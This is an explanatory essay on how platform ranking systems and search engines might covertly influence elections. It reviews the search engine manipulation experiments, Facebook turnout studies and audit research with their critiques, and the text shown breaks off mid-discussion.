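# How platform companies can covertly shape public opinion through ranking, and what this means for democracy

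## How ranking works and when its influence is covert

Search engines, social media apps and video platforms hold far more material than anyone can read or watch, so they use ranking systems, which are software that selects the posts, videos or search results a person sees and puts them in order. Most social media platforms show an algorithmic feed, which selects and orders posts mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement means measurable reactions such as likes, replies, reposts, clicks and viewing time. The older alternative is a chronological feed, which shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first.

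Much of the public now gets its news this way. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025, 54% of Americans had used social media or video platforms for news in the previous week, ahead of television at 50% and news sites and apps at 48%. Google promotes Discover, a feed of recommended news below the search box on phones, to more than three billion mobile users, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). AI chatbots were a smaller source. Across the 48 countries in the Reuters survey, 7% of people used one for news each week, as did 15% of those under 25. These tools return an AI answer, which is text that a language model writes in reply to a query, in place of or above a list of links.

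### From a pool of posts to an ordered list

A platform may hold billions of posts, and scoring them all for every user would take too long, so ranking starts with a fast, rough program that cuts the pool down. Narayanan says this usually leaves a few hundred candidates. On X, formerly Twitter, it leaves a few thousand, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the ranking code that X published in August 2026. One part of X's system supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another searches for posts that look promising given the user's history, including posts by strangers.

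Next, a machine-learning model estimates the chance that the user will like each candidate post, reply to it, share it and so on. X's model makes about sixty such estimates per post, including some for unwelcome reactions such as blocking the author. The estimates are based on an enormous record of how similar users reacted to similar posts. By Narayanan's calculation, someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years and skips half the videos leaves more than half a million data points. Even so, the predictions about any one person are poor. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The systems are much better at finding posts that large numbers of people will react to, and this matters more for politics than predicting what one person will do.

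Sixty probabilities do not make an order, so the system needs one number per post. The standard method is to multiply each probability by a weight and add up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The probabilities come out of a trained model. People choose the weights.

Suppose the posts that could be shown to a user include a news report and a provocative post. The model predicts a 5% chance that the user will like the report and a 1% chance that they will reply to it. For the provocative post, it predicts a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. We keep the value of a like at 1 and compare two values for a reply.

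| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply is worth 0.5 | Score if a reply is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report | 5% | 1% | 0.055 | 0.15 |
| Provocation | 2% | 5% | 0.045 | 0.52 |

With the low weight, the report ranks first with a score of 0.05 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.055. With the high weight, the provocation scores more than three times as high as the report. The two posts tie when a reply is worth exactly 0.75, and any higher value puts the provocation first. The posts and the user are the same in both cases. Someone has changed the order by editing the weight on replies, without writing any rule about politics.

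In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by what it called "meaningful social interactions", with a formula that gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. In 2020, after staff found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, the company cut this to 1.5 times. It left the weight on comments high, and Narayanan suspects that the correction also backfired, because divisive posts attract comments. He can't confirm this because the weights became public through documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee, and few of those documents date from after the first half of 2020.

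A weight in such a formula multiplies a prediction about one viewer, not the number of likes or complaints a post has already collected, though it is commonly misread that way. In X's August code, a reply had ten times the weight of a like, but this did not make one actual reply worth ten actual likes. Replies are rarer, as JOPR explains, so the small predicted chance of one needs a larger weight to affect the score.

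Hand-written rules then adjust the sum. X's system lowers the score of each additional post by the same author, so that a prolific account cannot fill the screen. It cuts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by a quarter, and occasionally raises the score of a post by somebody with few followers. Separate checks decide whether a post may appear at all, and they are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The August code also contained a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, which removed certain posts from recommendations because of Brazilian electoral law. Of the few thousand candidate posts at the start, 35 reach the user.

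Search engines also narrow a large pool to a short ordered list, but the search term limits what can plausibly appear on it. A feed has no search term, so in Narayanan's judgement the company has almost complete control over what to recommend.

### What position does to attention

The order of items matters mainly because people don't read everything in front of them. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. People also see items in sequence, which gives those at the top an advantage regardless of their content.

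Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, measured that advantage with an imitation of the Reddit page shown to visitors who have not logged in. They took sets of ten real posts and rotated each set so that every post appeared at every position while keeping its neighbours. They then gave 585 American Reddit users two minutes per set to pick one to three posts they would like to read further. The same post had about 40% lower odds of being picked in positions six to ten than at the top. An interest in the post's topic, declared beforehand, raised the odds by about 40%. Moving a post from the lower half of the page to the top therefore raised its odds somewhat more than a reader's interest in the topic did.

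The participants also rated posts for relevance, quality and whether they seemed exaggerated or misleading. A higher position made people more inclined to open a post but had no detectable effect on these ratings. The study used static screenshots of ten posts at a time, and a low position may hurt a post's chances of being opened more in a real feed that scrolls endlessly.

Position also affects which political news people click. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 370 Americans chose one article from a randomly ordered list of ten on each of four contested topics. The top article drew 17.8% of clicks and the bottom one 7.8%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. On climate change, however, position did not significantly improve the prediction of what people clicked. Displayed popularity affected choices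 at least as much as position did. Articles with the highest randomly assigned like counts drew 21% of clicks, compared with 7.2% for those with the lowest.

### When influence is covert

Influence is covert, in the strict sense, when the people it affects aren't told its source, its criterion or how it has changed. It doesn't require an intent to manipulate. An engineer who gives replies more weight in the ranking may only want longer visits, but provocative posts still rise in the feed. According to a Knight First Amendment Institute paper, companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these figures indicate attention they can sell to advertisers.

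The most familiar kind of covert ranking uses undisclosed criteria. According to the computer scientist Laura Edelson (2025) in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, most users have almost no idea how their feeds work, and outsiders have to piece it together from patents, academic papers and leaks. X is the only major network to publish parts of its recommendation code. Researchers who examined the version available early in 2026 were unimpressed, and John Thickstun of Cornell University called it "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. The August release, which Pensler reported on 14 August 2026 in *Auf GitHub*, also included the system that filters problematic content. Social Media Today reported that X had also begun testing a tool that lists the labels limiting the reach of a user's posts,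 though only with a random group of accounts at least a year old.

A company may also publish its criteria and then change them or make exceptions without announcing it. *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that platforms adjust their weights often. A published table of weights therefore has to be kept up to date to stay accurate. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who follows the code releases, listed five successive values for a single weight between August and December 2026 and noted that one relevant switch was missing from the public code.

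Exceptions for particular posts are even harder to see. A platform can demote a post, which means showing it lower or to fewer people while leaving it online. The author's followers can still find it, and because reach varies widely from post to post, a demotion looks the same from outside as ordinary low reach. A small demotion can greatly reduce a post's reach. In a simulation by Narayanan, a 10% cut in the chance that users see a post barely changed its reach, but a 20% cut reduced it tenfold because the post stopped passing from one circle of users to the next. Users also sometimes accuse a platform of suppressing posts that were simply unpopular. X's Brazilian election filter, by contrast, is an exception that anyone can read in the code, with the statute quoted beside it.

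Ranking can also be covert in a looser sense, when people can see the ordering but do not notice how it affects them. In the Reddit experiment, only 27 of the 585 participants named position as a reason for their choices, while 550 named the content of the post. Chan and colleagues also cite an older study by Eslami and colleagues in which more than half of 40 Facebook users did not know that software arranged their feed.

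These kinds of covertness call for different remedies. Publishing the code deals with undisclosed criteria, and keeping a dated public record would deal with unannounced changes. Neither would do much for someone who clicks the top item and thinks only the headline drew them. Newspaper front pages have always influenced readers in this way, but everyone who buys the paper sees the same front page, so rivals and critics can argue about it publicly. That is harder with a personalised feed, because only one person sees it.

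### What influence can act on, and how researchers measure it

Arguments about the power of ranking often conflate five outcomes that need separate evidence. Suppose the provocation in the example above is about immigration, and a change of weights ranks it and many similar posts higher. This first changes exposure, meaning what people see, not what they click on or believe. After some weeks, a user may come to think of immigration as the country's most pressing issue without changing her opinion about it. She may adopt a factual belief, such as that arrivals have doubled when they have fallen. Her attitude may shift towards a party or a stricter law. She may also vote differently or not vote.

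The company directly controls only exposure. Any later effect depends on the user, who has existing loyalties and other sources, and it can fade at any stage. In the Reddit experiment the effect stopped early, since position changed what people chose to open but not how much they trusted it. The boldest claims are about later effects, such as the search engine manipulation effect, a shift in opinions or voting preferences that occurs when someone orders search results to favour one side. A large effect on exposure is not evidence of an effect on votes, and finding no change in attitudes does not rule out a change in which issues people think about.

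One of the two main methods researchers outside the companies use is the audit, which records what a ranking system shows to real accounts or to sock puppets, artificial accounts that imitate users of a certain age, place or political leaning. Auditors often look for amplification, which means showing content to more people than a stated baseline would, usually a chronological feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports one such audit of Twitter, in which users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking system picked for them. An audit can establish what a system displays but not how that affects anyone's beliefs. Auditors also have to choose the baseline, and Narayanan notes that chronological feeds, too, favour accounts that already have a large reach.

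A field experiment randomly changes what some users experience on a real platform, for instance by moving half of them to a chronological feed for some weeks, and then compares the two groups' behaviour and survey answers. Researchers usually report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between the groups as assigned, including people who ignored the change. Platforms run such experiments all the time, and outsiders can run them without a company's help, using a browser extension that reorders posts on users' screens. Random assignment makes these experiments the best available evidence on cause and effect, but they can miss effects that matter for democracy. If politicians learn that uncivil posts spread well and become less civil, this affects users in both groups, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal it.

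Some people think hidden ranking can decide close elections. Others think its effects are small because people mostly choose what they see. Some critics regard undisclosed ranking power as undemocratic whatever its effects. Their opponents regard ranking as editorial speech and think state control of it is the greater danger.

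## The view that hidden ranking can decide close elections

Some people believe that a company running a search engine or a social network could secretly decide a close election. The two best-known advocates of this view are Robert Epstein, a psychologist at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology, a nonprofit in California, and Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard. Epstein thinks a search engine can win over undecided voters by changing which pages they read about the candidates, while Zittrain thinks a social network can influence who votes.

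In *America's Digital Shield*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Epstein (2023) claimed that Google had already swung American elections. The reasoning is that many elections are close, with nearly a quarter of national elections worldwide ending with a margin under 3%. Some voters decide late and look up the candidates online, where they mostly read the top results. If those results favour one candidate, some of these voters will move towards that candidate, and few will notice why. The other side can answer a hostile newspaper or television advertisement but not a ranking, because in most countries one company handles nearly all searches. A results page also disappears when the user closes it, so nobody can check it later.

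Most of this depends on whether the order of results can change a vote, which the Reddit experiment didn't test.

### The 2015 experiments

For evidence, Epstein most often cites *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015), which reports five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India.

For each of the first three experiments, the researchers recruited 102 people around San Diego and asked them about an election they knew almost nothing about, the 2010 contest between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott for prime minister of Australia. Participants read a short biography of each candidate, rated them, and said whom they would vote for if they had to choose that day. They then spent up to 15 minutes researching the candidates on Kadoodle, an imitation of Google that offered 30 real search results on five pages, and answered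 the same questions again.

All participants could open the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed between groups. Independent raters had judged how strongly each page favoured one candidate. One group saw the pages that favoured Gillard first, then the neutral ones, then those that favoured Abbott. Another group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw a ranking that favoured neither. Participants spent about ten and a half minutes searching, mostly on the first page of results, so people in the Gillard group mainly read arguments for Gillard. The ranking affected their opinions by determining which of these arguments they read.

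Epstein and Robertson counted how many people in the two biased groups chose the favoured candidate before and after the search. They called the percentage increase "vote manipulation power", or VMP. In the first experiment the count rose from 31 to 46, a VMP of 48.4%. The table shows all five results, and also gives each gain as a share of everyone in the biased groups, which is more intuitive.

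| Experiment | Participants | Chose the favoured candidate, before and after | VMP | Gain as a share of the biased groups | Gave no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 102 | 31 → 46 of 68 | 48.4% | 22% | 75% |
| San Diego, light disguise | 102 | 30 → 49 of 68 | 63.3% | 28% | 85% |
| San Diego, stronger disguise | 102 | 30 → 41 of 68 | 36.7% | 16% | 100% |
| United States, online | 2,100 | 701 → 961 of 1,400 | 37.1% | 19% | 91.4% |
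| India, during the 2014 election | 2,150 | 728 → 805 of 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6% | 99.5% |

The researchers disguised the bias by swapping two search results. In the second experiment they swapped the 4th and 27th, so that one of the six results on the first page favoured the other candidate. In the third they swapped the 3rd and 28th, which put the opposing page higher. No participant in the third experiment showed any sign of noticing the bias, but the ranking still shifted votes.

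Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that they probably missed some people who noticed the bias. To avoid planting the idea of bias, they asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" people, then searched the written comments for words that suggested awareness. They also found that noticing the bias did not protect people from it. In the national experiment, the VMP was 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed and 36.3% among the rest. They suspect that people trust the order of search results so much that they take a one-sided list as proof that one candidate is better.

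One objection is that Americans have no reason to hold firm views about Australian politicians. In the national online experiment, which used the stronger disguise, the VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew them well. Epstein and Robertson therefore ran their fifth experiment in India during the 2014 parliamentary election, with English-speaking voters who had not yet cast a ballot. The candidates were Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal and Narendra Modi, and participants rated their familiarity with each at about 8 out of 10. Each of the three groups saw a ranking that favoured a different candidate.

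The VMP fell to 10.6% in this experiment. On a scale of voting likelihood from −5 to +5, Gandhi gained 0.16 points among people whose results favoured him and lost 0.04 and 0.18 points in the other two groups. This is the most realistic of the five experiments, and its effect was real but small.

Much of the paper's headline claim that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more" comes from how Epstein and Robertson adjusted the Indian data. They removed 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate, which raised the VMP to 19.8%. Before the search, 728 people chose the favoured candidate, and afterwards 805 did. Removing the 56 lowers the first count to 672 but leaves the second unchanged, so the higher figure includes only the 133 people who moved towards the candidate. The researchers justified this by arguing that a search engine with detailed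 profiles of its users wouldn't send biased rankings to people likely to react against them. But they identified those people by looking at how they had reacted, which a search engine would have to predict in advance.

Epstein also often quotes a figure of 80%, which was the VMP among moderate Republicans in the national American experiment. In *Watching the watchers*, a critique for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, Katharina Zweig compares the search for such groups to throwing dice until a lucky run turns up. Researchers who split a sample by age, income, party, state and marital status will find some small group with a very high figure by chance.

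### The largest margin that biased ranking could overturn

Epstein and Robertson used the VMP to estimate how close a two-candidate election must be for a search engine to change the winner:

W = i × u × VMP

W is the largest winning margin, as a share of all votes, that biased rankings could overturn. The proportion of voters with internet access is i, and the proportion of those voters who are undecided is u.

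Suppose that a million people vote, 80% of them have internet access, and 10% of those are undecided. The search engine can then reach 80,000 undecided voters. If they would otherwise split evenly, a VMP of 25% raises the favoured candidate's 40,000 votes by a quarter, to 50,000, and leaves the opponent with 30,000. The lead of 20,000 is 2% of all votes, enough to cancel an equal deficit among everyone else. The formula gives the same result, 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.02, whatever the size of the electorate.

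The VMP in this example was 25%, but only 10,000 people, or one in eight of the undecided, changed sides. Epstein and Robertson nonetheless describe the VMP in their formula as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. Zweig's main objection to this reading is that the VMP adds one group's shift towards one candidate to another group's shift towards the other, whereas a real manipulator would push in a single direction. The formula still works in a two-candidate race, because everyone who changes sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, which moves the margin by two. But anyone who reads a VMP as the share of people who changed their minds roughly doubles the true figure. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a 2025 paper in Epstein's series, contains this mistake in its summary of the 2015 results, which says that bias can shift between 20% and 80% of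 undecided voters.

With three candidates the VMP is harder still to interpret, and Zweig gives a hypothetical case in which it exceeds 100%. She prefers to count people directly, and by her count the biased rankings in India persuaded between 2% and 4% of participants, depending on the candidate. She also doubts that the Indian participants were undecided, since many seem to have had a clear preference from the start.

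If we apply the Indian result to the example above, where 8% of the electorate is both online and undecided, biased results that win over 3.6% of those people change the votes of about 0.3% of the electorate. That could overturn a margin of at most 0.6%, and only if all of them switched from the main rival. Epstein and Robertson cite a study by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, who estimated that the arrival of Fox News on local cable shifted between 0.4% and 0.7% of votes to Republicans in 2000. On Epstein and Robertson's most realistic data, one session with a biased search engine has a smaller effect than that, although they call the Fox effect small next to theirs.

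The factor i is also a generous estimate, since it measures internet access rather than how many undecided voters look up the candidates. Everyone in the experiments searched because the researchers asked them to. If only half of undecided voters research the candidates on a search engine, the margin in each of these examples halves.

The formula also doesn't account for time. Participants stated their preference minutes after searching, and Epstein and Robertson concede that shifts produced in a laboratory sometimes last only hours. But they argue that a company set on changing an election would show voters biased results repeatedly for weeks or months, and they expect preferences formed this way to last and grow stronger.

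### Replications, warnings and repeated searches

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people and tested whether warnings reduce the effect. They used the 2015 British election between David Cameron and Ed Miliband and collected their data in the days before the vote. Few participants could vote in that election, though, because 86% came from the United States and 11% from India.

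Among the 1,200 people who saw no warning, the VMP was 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in the earlier national experiment. Another 1,200 saw a banner above the results with a warning that the ranking was biased and the name of the candidate it favoured, and their VMP was 22.1%. The remaining 1,200 saw the banner and a label beside each result showing which candidate it supported, and their VMP was 13.8%. The labels seem to have reduced the VMP by changing what people read. Participants could see that the results began to favour the other candidate at the 16th place, and many more of them clicked there.

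Even with explicit labels on every result, about a third of the effect remained. It disappeared only when the ranking alternated between pages for one candidate and pages for the other, which the researchers compare to an equal-time rule in broadcasting. Without a warning, people who noticed the bias shifted much further than those who didn't (67.9% against 36.8%). When a warning banner was shown, those who noticed the bias shifted less than the others. Apparently, noticing a bias does little to protect people unless they are also told its direction. A company that tilted its results on purpose would be unlikely to label them, so the researchers proposed a browser extension that would independently rate pages and show the warnings.

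Biased search results can also shift opinions on subjects other than candidates. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, ran the same procedure with 1,137 Americans on three other topics. Biased results raised the number of people who took the favoured side by 25.0% on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, by 30.9% on whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and by 17.8% on whether people are born gay or choose to be. These figures apply to people without strong beliefs on the topic, because the researchers excluded everyone else. In the experiment on artificial intelligence, which didn't use the disguise, 38% of people in the biased groups noticed the bias.

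Two objections apply to all of this work. Participants saw biased results only once, and real voters also hear from campaigns, friends, newspapers and television, which could outweigh a search engine's influence. Epstein answers the second by arguing that those other sources compete with one another, while a dominant search engine has no competitor that could cancel its bias. The Indian experiment partly supports him, because it found an effect in the middle of an intense campaign. But it also suggests that the campaign, or familiarity with the candidates, removed most of the effect.

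*The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (Epstein, Newland and Tang, 2025) addresses the objection about single exposure. Its search experiment used Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump as the candidates. The 528 participants, recruited in May 2016, said they had not yet decided how to vote. The VMP was 14.3% after one biased search, 20.2% after two and 22.6% after three. In similar experiments, it reached 69.1% with an imitation of Twitter and 98.6% with an imitation of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which gives one spoken answer instead of a list.

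Repetition increased the effect, as Epstein predicted, though each search added less than the one before (14.3 points, then 5.9, then 2.4). He had speculated that exposures would simply add up, but on these numbers the effect of search looks more likely to level off at around 25%. These results show only that the effect builds over successive searches, not whether a preference formed in May would have lasted until the vote in November.

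One biased search produced a VMP of 10.6% in India and 14.3% in the United States among people who knew the candidates, and between 36.7% and 63.3% among people who didn't. The larger figures may be a reasonable guide to local elections, primaries and referendums on obscure questions, where voters start out knowing little, but they are a poor guide to presidential races, which Epstein mostly writes about.

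### Prompting only one side to vote

Zittrain's 2014 New Republic article, *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, describes how Facebook could swing an election without changing anyone's mind. In his scenario, Mark Zuckerberg favours a candidate, and Facebook can predict its users' party from what they like. On election day it reminds that candidate's supporters to vote but doesn't remind the other side's, so turnout rises on one side only. Zittrain calls this "digital gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party, and he applies the term to any site that distributes information to serve its own ideology.

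Zittrain argues that such a scheme would be hard to detect and easy to excuse. Those with a reason to complain are the people who didn't get the reminder, and they may never learn that it existed. Feeds and search results have no agreed normal state that users could compare them with to notice a change. Platforms' terms of service already reserve the right to arrange content as they like. The main deterrent he sees is commercial, since users who found out might leave.

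The idea rests on an experiment that Facebook and political scientists ran on 61 million American users on the day of the 2010 congressional election. Almost all of them saw a message at the top of their feeds with a link to find their polling place, a button to announce that they had voted, and photos of friends who had already clicked it. Smaller groups saw the same message without the photos, or no message. The researchers then matched about 6.3 million of these users with public voting records.

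*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond et al., 2012) reports that people who saw Facebook's voting reminder with their friends' photos were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw nothing. The standard error was 0.17, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.7 points. The reminder without friends had no effect on turnout, according to Scientific American. In Live Science's *Facebook Friends Carry Huge Influence on Voter Turnout*, James Fowler, one of the researchers, said that someone whose close friend had received the message was also 0.224% more likely to vote. The team estimated that the message brought 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their friends, or 340,000 in total. Zittrain's article counts the direct votes twice by treating the 340,000 as additional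 to the 60,000.

Facebook repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. Jones, Bond and colleagues analysed the results in *Social influence and political mobilization* (2017), using 15 million users matched with voting records. Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to get the messages and 73.91% among people assigned to get none. After adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010, the difference was 0.24 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). They estimated the number of votes by multiplying the effect by the number of matched users who had received the messages, then scaling up for the states whose records they lacked. This gave 90,000 additional votes from the messages directly and 180,000 through friends. They assumed no effect on the many users they couldn't match, so the real total may be higher.

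If Facebook had sent the 2012 messages only to supporters of one party, they would have produced roughly half of the 270,000 extra votes, all for the same side. That is 135,000 out of some 129 million votes, or about 0.1%. Florida's share would have been around 8,000, which could have reversed George W. Bush's 537-vote win there in 2000 but not Barack Obama's win by about 74,000 in 2012. Zittrain is right that a platform could decide an election this way, provided that the election is extremely close.

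The experiments also provide weaker evidence about ranking than people often assume. Facebook placed the reminder in a banner above the feed and did not reorder posts. In 2012 the researchers separately tested stories in the feed about friends who had voted, the part of the experiment most like ranking. Those stories raised turnout by an estimated 0.10 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, and had no detectable effect on close friends, although the banner did.

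In *What would happen if Twitter sent consequential messages*, Epstein, Tyagi and Wang (2023) put one tweet disparaging a candidate among 30 neutral ones on an imitation of Twitter, and undecided voters shifted towards the opponent by 32.4%. With five such tweets, the shift was 87.0%. Even then, only about 2% of participants suspected bias. But the tweets were openly negative about a named candidate and the experiment measured preferences, so it doesn't show that a neutral reminder sent to one side would win an election.

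Zittrain doesn't accuse any company of having done this. He opposes a law against it because he thinks American companies have a constitutional right to present content as they see fit. He would rather have platforms volunteer to become "information fiduciaries", bound to put their users' interests first, as doctors and lawyers are. Such a platform would promise never to personalise content to serve its own political aims, and the government could reward it with tax breaks or legal immunities.

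### Epstein's claims about real elections

Epstein makes much larger claims. He told the Senate subcommittee that Google alone had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Clinton in 2016, helped to defeat Trump in 2020, and stopped a Republican wave in 2022. Without monitoring, he said, Google could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million votes in the 2024 presidential election. In an article for ProMarket, a website about competition policy, he wrote that Google has probably been determining the outcomes of more than 25% of the world's national elections for several years. He says he leans left and objects to any private monopoly having this power.

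Epstein's evidence comes from the experiments, which give him a rate of persuasion, and from a monitoring project he began in 2016, which records what Google and other platforms show real voters on their own computers. He compares the project to Nielsen's measurement of television audiences. Recording from real users is a sensible response to a problem he and Robertson described in 2015, that a company could send biased rankings only to susceptible voters and show regulators a fair one. For the 2022 elections, the project saved 2.5 million items, such as search results, search suggestions and recommended videos, from 2,742 voters in ten swing states. By the end of 2023 it had more than 13,000 volunteers in all 50 states and had saved over 66 million items. Epstein says the recordings show extreme political bias.

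Even if the recordings do show that Google's results leaned towards Clinton, the figure of 2.6 million votes is an estimate, made by applying a rate of persuasion from an experiment to an electorate. That rate varies at least fourfold depending on how well people know the candidates, and in 2016 almost every American had an opinion of Clinton and Trump. Clinton won the popular vote by about 2.9 million, slightly more than the estimate.

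The claim about 25% of national elections is weaker still. It resembles the 2015 paper's observation that nearly a quarter of national elections have margins under 3%, which is roughly the range that Epstein and Robertson thought biased ranking could affect. That would mean only that a search engine could have swung those elections, not that it did. Google's rankings could have determined all of them only if, in each one, they favoured the candidate who would otherwise have lost.

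A results page can lean towards a candidate without anyone intending it, because the news coverage does or because more people link to her supporters' sites. Recording such a lean would therefore not be enough to prove rigging, although Epstein told the senators that a complete monitoring system would yield "incontrovertible evidence of election rigging". Epstein and Robertson made this point in 2015, when they wrote that a company could always attribute a lean to "organic" forces. They added that an accidental lean would change votes just as effectively as a deliberate one, and that algorithms may already have helped determine who became leaders without anybody intending it. This argument is better than the one about rigging because it needs no conspiracy, but it doesn't support the claim that Google chose to defeat Trump.

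Epstein's best evidence for a deliberate choice is what happened after he shared his data with Senators Ted Cruz, Ron Johnson and Mike Lee. The senators wrote to Google's chief executive, and Epstein says the political bias in the search results disappeared that same day, as did the home-page reminders to vote that Google had been showing to one side more than the other. If that is accurate, it is close to what Zittrain imagined. But the account is Epstein's own, and because Google often changes its results and home page, the timing alone can't establish why they changed.

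In their 2025 paper, Epstein and colleagues acknowledge critics who consider the VMP a poor measure, deny that Google's results are biased, or expect any bias to be lost among the many influences on a voter. They point out that the articles making these criticisms had not been peer reviewed, and argue that their experiments probably underestimate the real effect because people search so often. But frequent searches would increase the effect only if Google's actual results consistently favored one side.

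## The view that people mostly choose what they see

Many social scientists doubt that ranking has much political influence of its own. They argue that people come to a platform with interests and party loyalties, and that ranking systems mostly follow those interests because they predict what each user will react to. They also argue that a few weeks of different content rarely changes a political belief. If they are right, a one-sided feed mostly reflects what its user wanted, and the shifts that Epstein produced in the laboratory would largely disappear among real voters.

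The best-known defence of this position is *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature. Budak and colleagues reviewed the behavioural research and concluded that false and extremist content reaches few people, that most of those people go looking for it, and that audience demand explains more of this exposure than algorithms do. They examined how platforms affect the spread of false and inflammatory material in normal operation, not what a company could do if it wanted a particular candidate to win.

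### Loyalties that come before the ranking

Newspapers often reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election. Budak and colleagues point out that these posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds, or one item in 25,000. Exposure to Russian influence accounts on Twitter was also very uneven, with 1% of users accounting for 70% of it.

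YouTube shows a similar pattern. In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of its users accounted for about 80% of the exposure to extremist channels. These viewers were more likely than others to have already expressed racial resentment and hostile sexism. Many subscribed to the channels or followed links from fringe sites such as 4chan. Only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to extremist videos. David Rothschild, a Microsoft economist and one of the review's five authors, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that people who come to YouTube for baking videos very rarely end up at Nazi websites. When Parler, a far-right social network, went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, people found as much fringe content as before on similar sites.

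Budak and colleagues cite research suggesting that media must repeat a message over time to persuade people, that competing messages weaken the effect, and that changes in attitude fade quickly. They also rely on Meta's 2020 experiment, in which three months without an algorithmic feed had no measurable effect on political attitudes. Epstein would answer that a dominant search engine can supply the repetition that persuasion needs. Other researchers reject the review's conclusion, and Scientific American reported that a separate Nature commentary had called online misinformation an even "bigger threat to democracy" than people think.

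### What Google showed and what people opened

The argument depends on evidence that ranking follows people's loyalties without adding to them. For search, the most detailed evidence is in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature* in 2023). Its lead author, Ronald Robertson, also co-wrote the 2015 paper on search manipulation.

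Most earlier researchers had only records of what people clicked. If a Republican reads a Fox News article after a search, a click record can't show whether Google put Fox at the top or whether she scrolled past four other outlets to reach it. To measure exposure directly, Robertson and colleagues asked Americans to install a browser extension that saved each Google results page as it appeared on their screens. They did this during the 2018 and 2020 election campaigns, and also surveyed the participants about their party loyalties. The extension saved more than 100,000 results pages from about 275 people in 2018 and more than 225,000 from over 400 people in 2020. The researchers also recorded which results people opened, counting any page visited within a minute of the search, and collected browser histories, which cover every site a person visited, whether or not Google had led there.

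They gave each news site a score based on who shared it on Twitter, from −1 if only Democrats shared it to 1 if only Republicans did. They scored each results page by averaging the scores of the news sites listed, with more weight on those near the top. The table shows the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
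| News they opened from the results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, strong partisans on opposite sides saw Google search results that differed in political leaning by about as much as the Washington Post differs from the New York Times. The news they visited differed by more than three times as much, roughly the difference between Fox News and Breitbart, a site further to the right.

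Differences in age, other personal characteristics and search wording explained most of the small gap in exposure. Even after the researchers adjusted for search wording, strong Republicans opened more right-leaning results than independents did. Strong Democrats didn't differ reliably from independents in what they opened from Google, but they visited more left-leaning news overall.

This is good evidence that Google was not sorting people into partisan bubbles. Its main weakness as an answer to Epstein is that it compares partisans with each other. If Google had put flattering stories about one candidate at the top of everybody's results in 2020, strong Democrats and strong Republicans would have seen the same biased pages, and the gap between them would have stayed close to zero. The scores also apply to whole sites, so a flattering and a hostile article about the same candidate get the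 same score if one newspaper published both. The participants were volunteers, and the extension recorded only the first page of results on desktop computers.

### Looking for a lean that everyone sees

Finding a lean shared by all users' search results requires someone to read the pages. Olsson, Madison and Ekström (2025), in *Is Google Liberal on Immigration?*, did this for eight Swedish search terms, including "integration", "Islam" and "crime and ethnicity". According to Petrova (2026), in *Does Google Search favor a liberal view on immigration?*, they ran the searches on one day in November 2020 from eight municipalities in southern Sweden, after clearing their cookies and search histories. Some municipalities were led by the Social Democrats and others by the Sweden Democrats, a party opposed to immigration. Five students then read the top 30 links for each term, 264 different pages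 in all, and rated each page's stance on immigration and how political it was.

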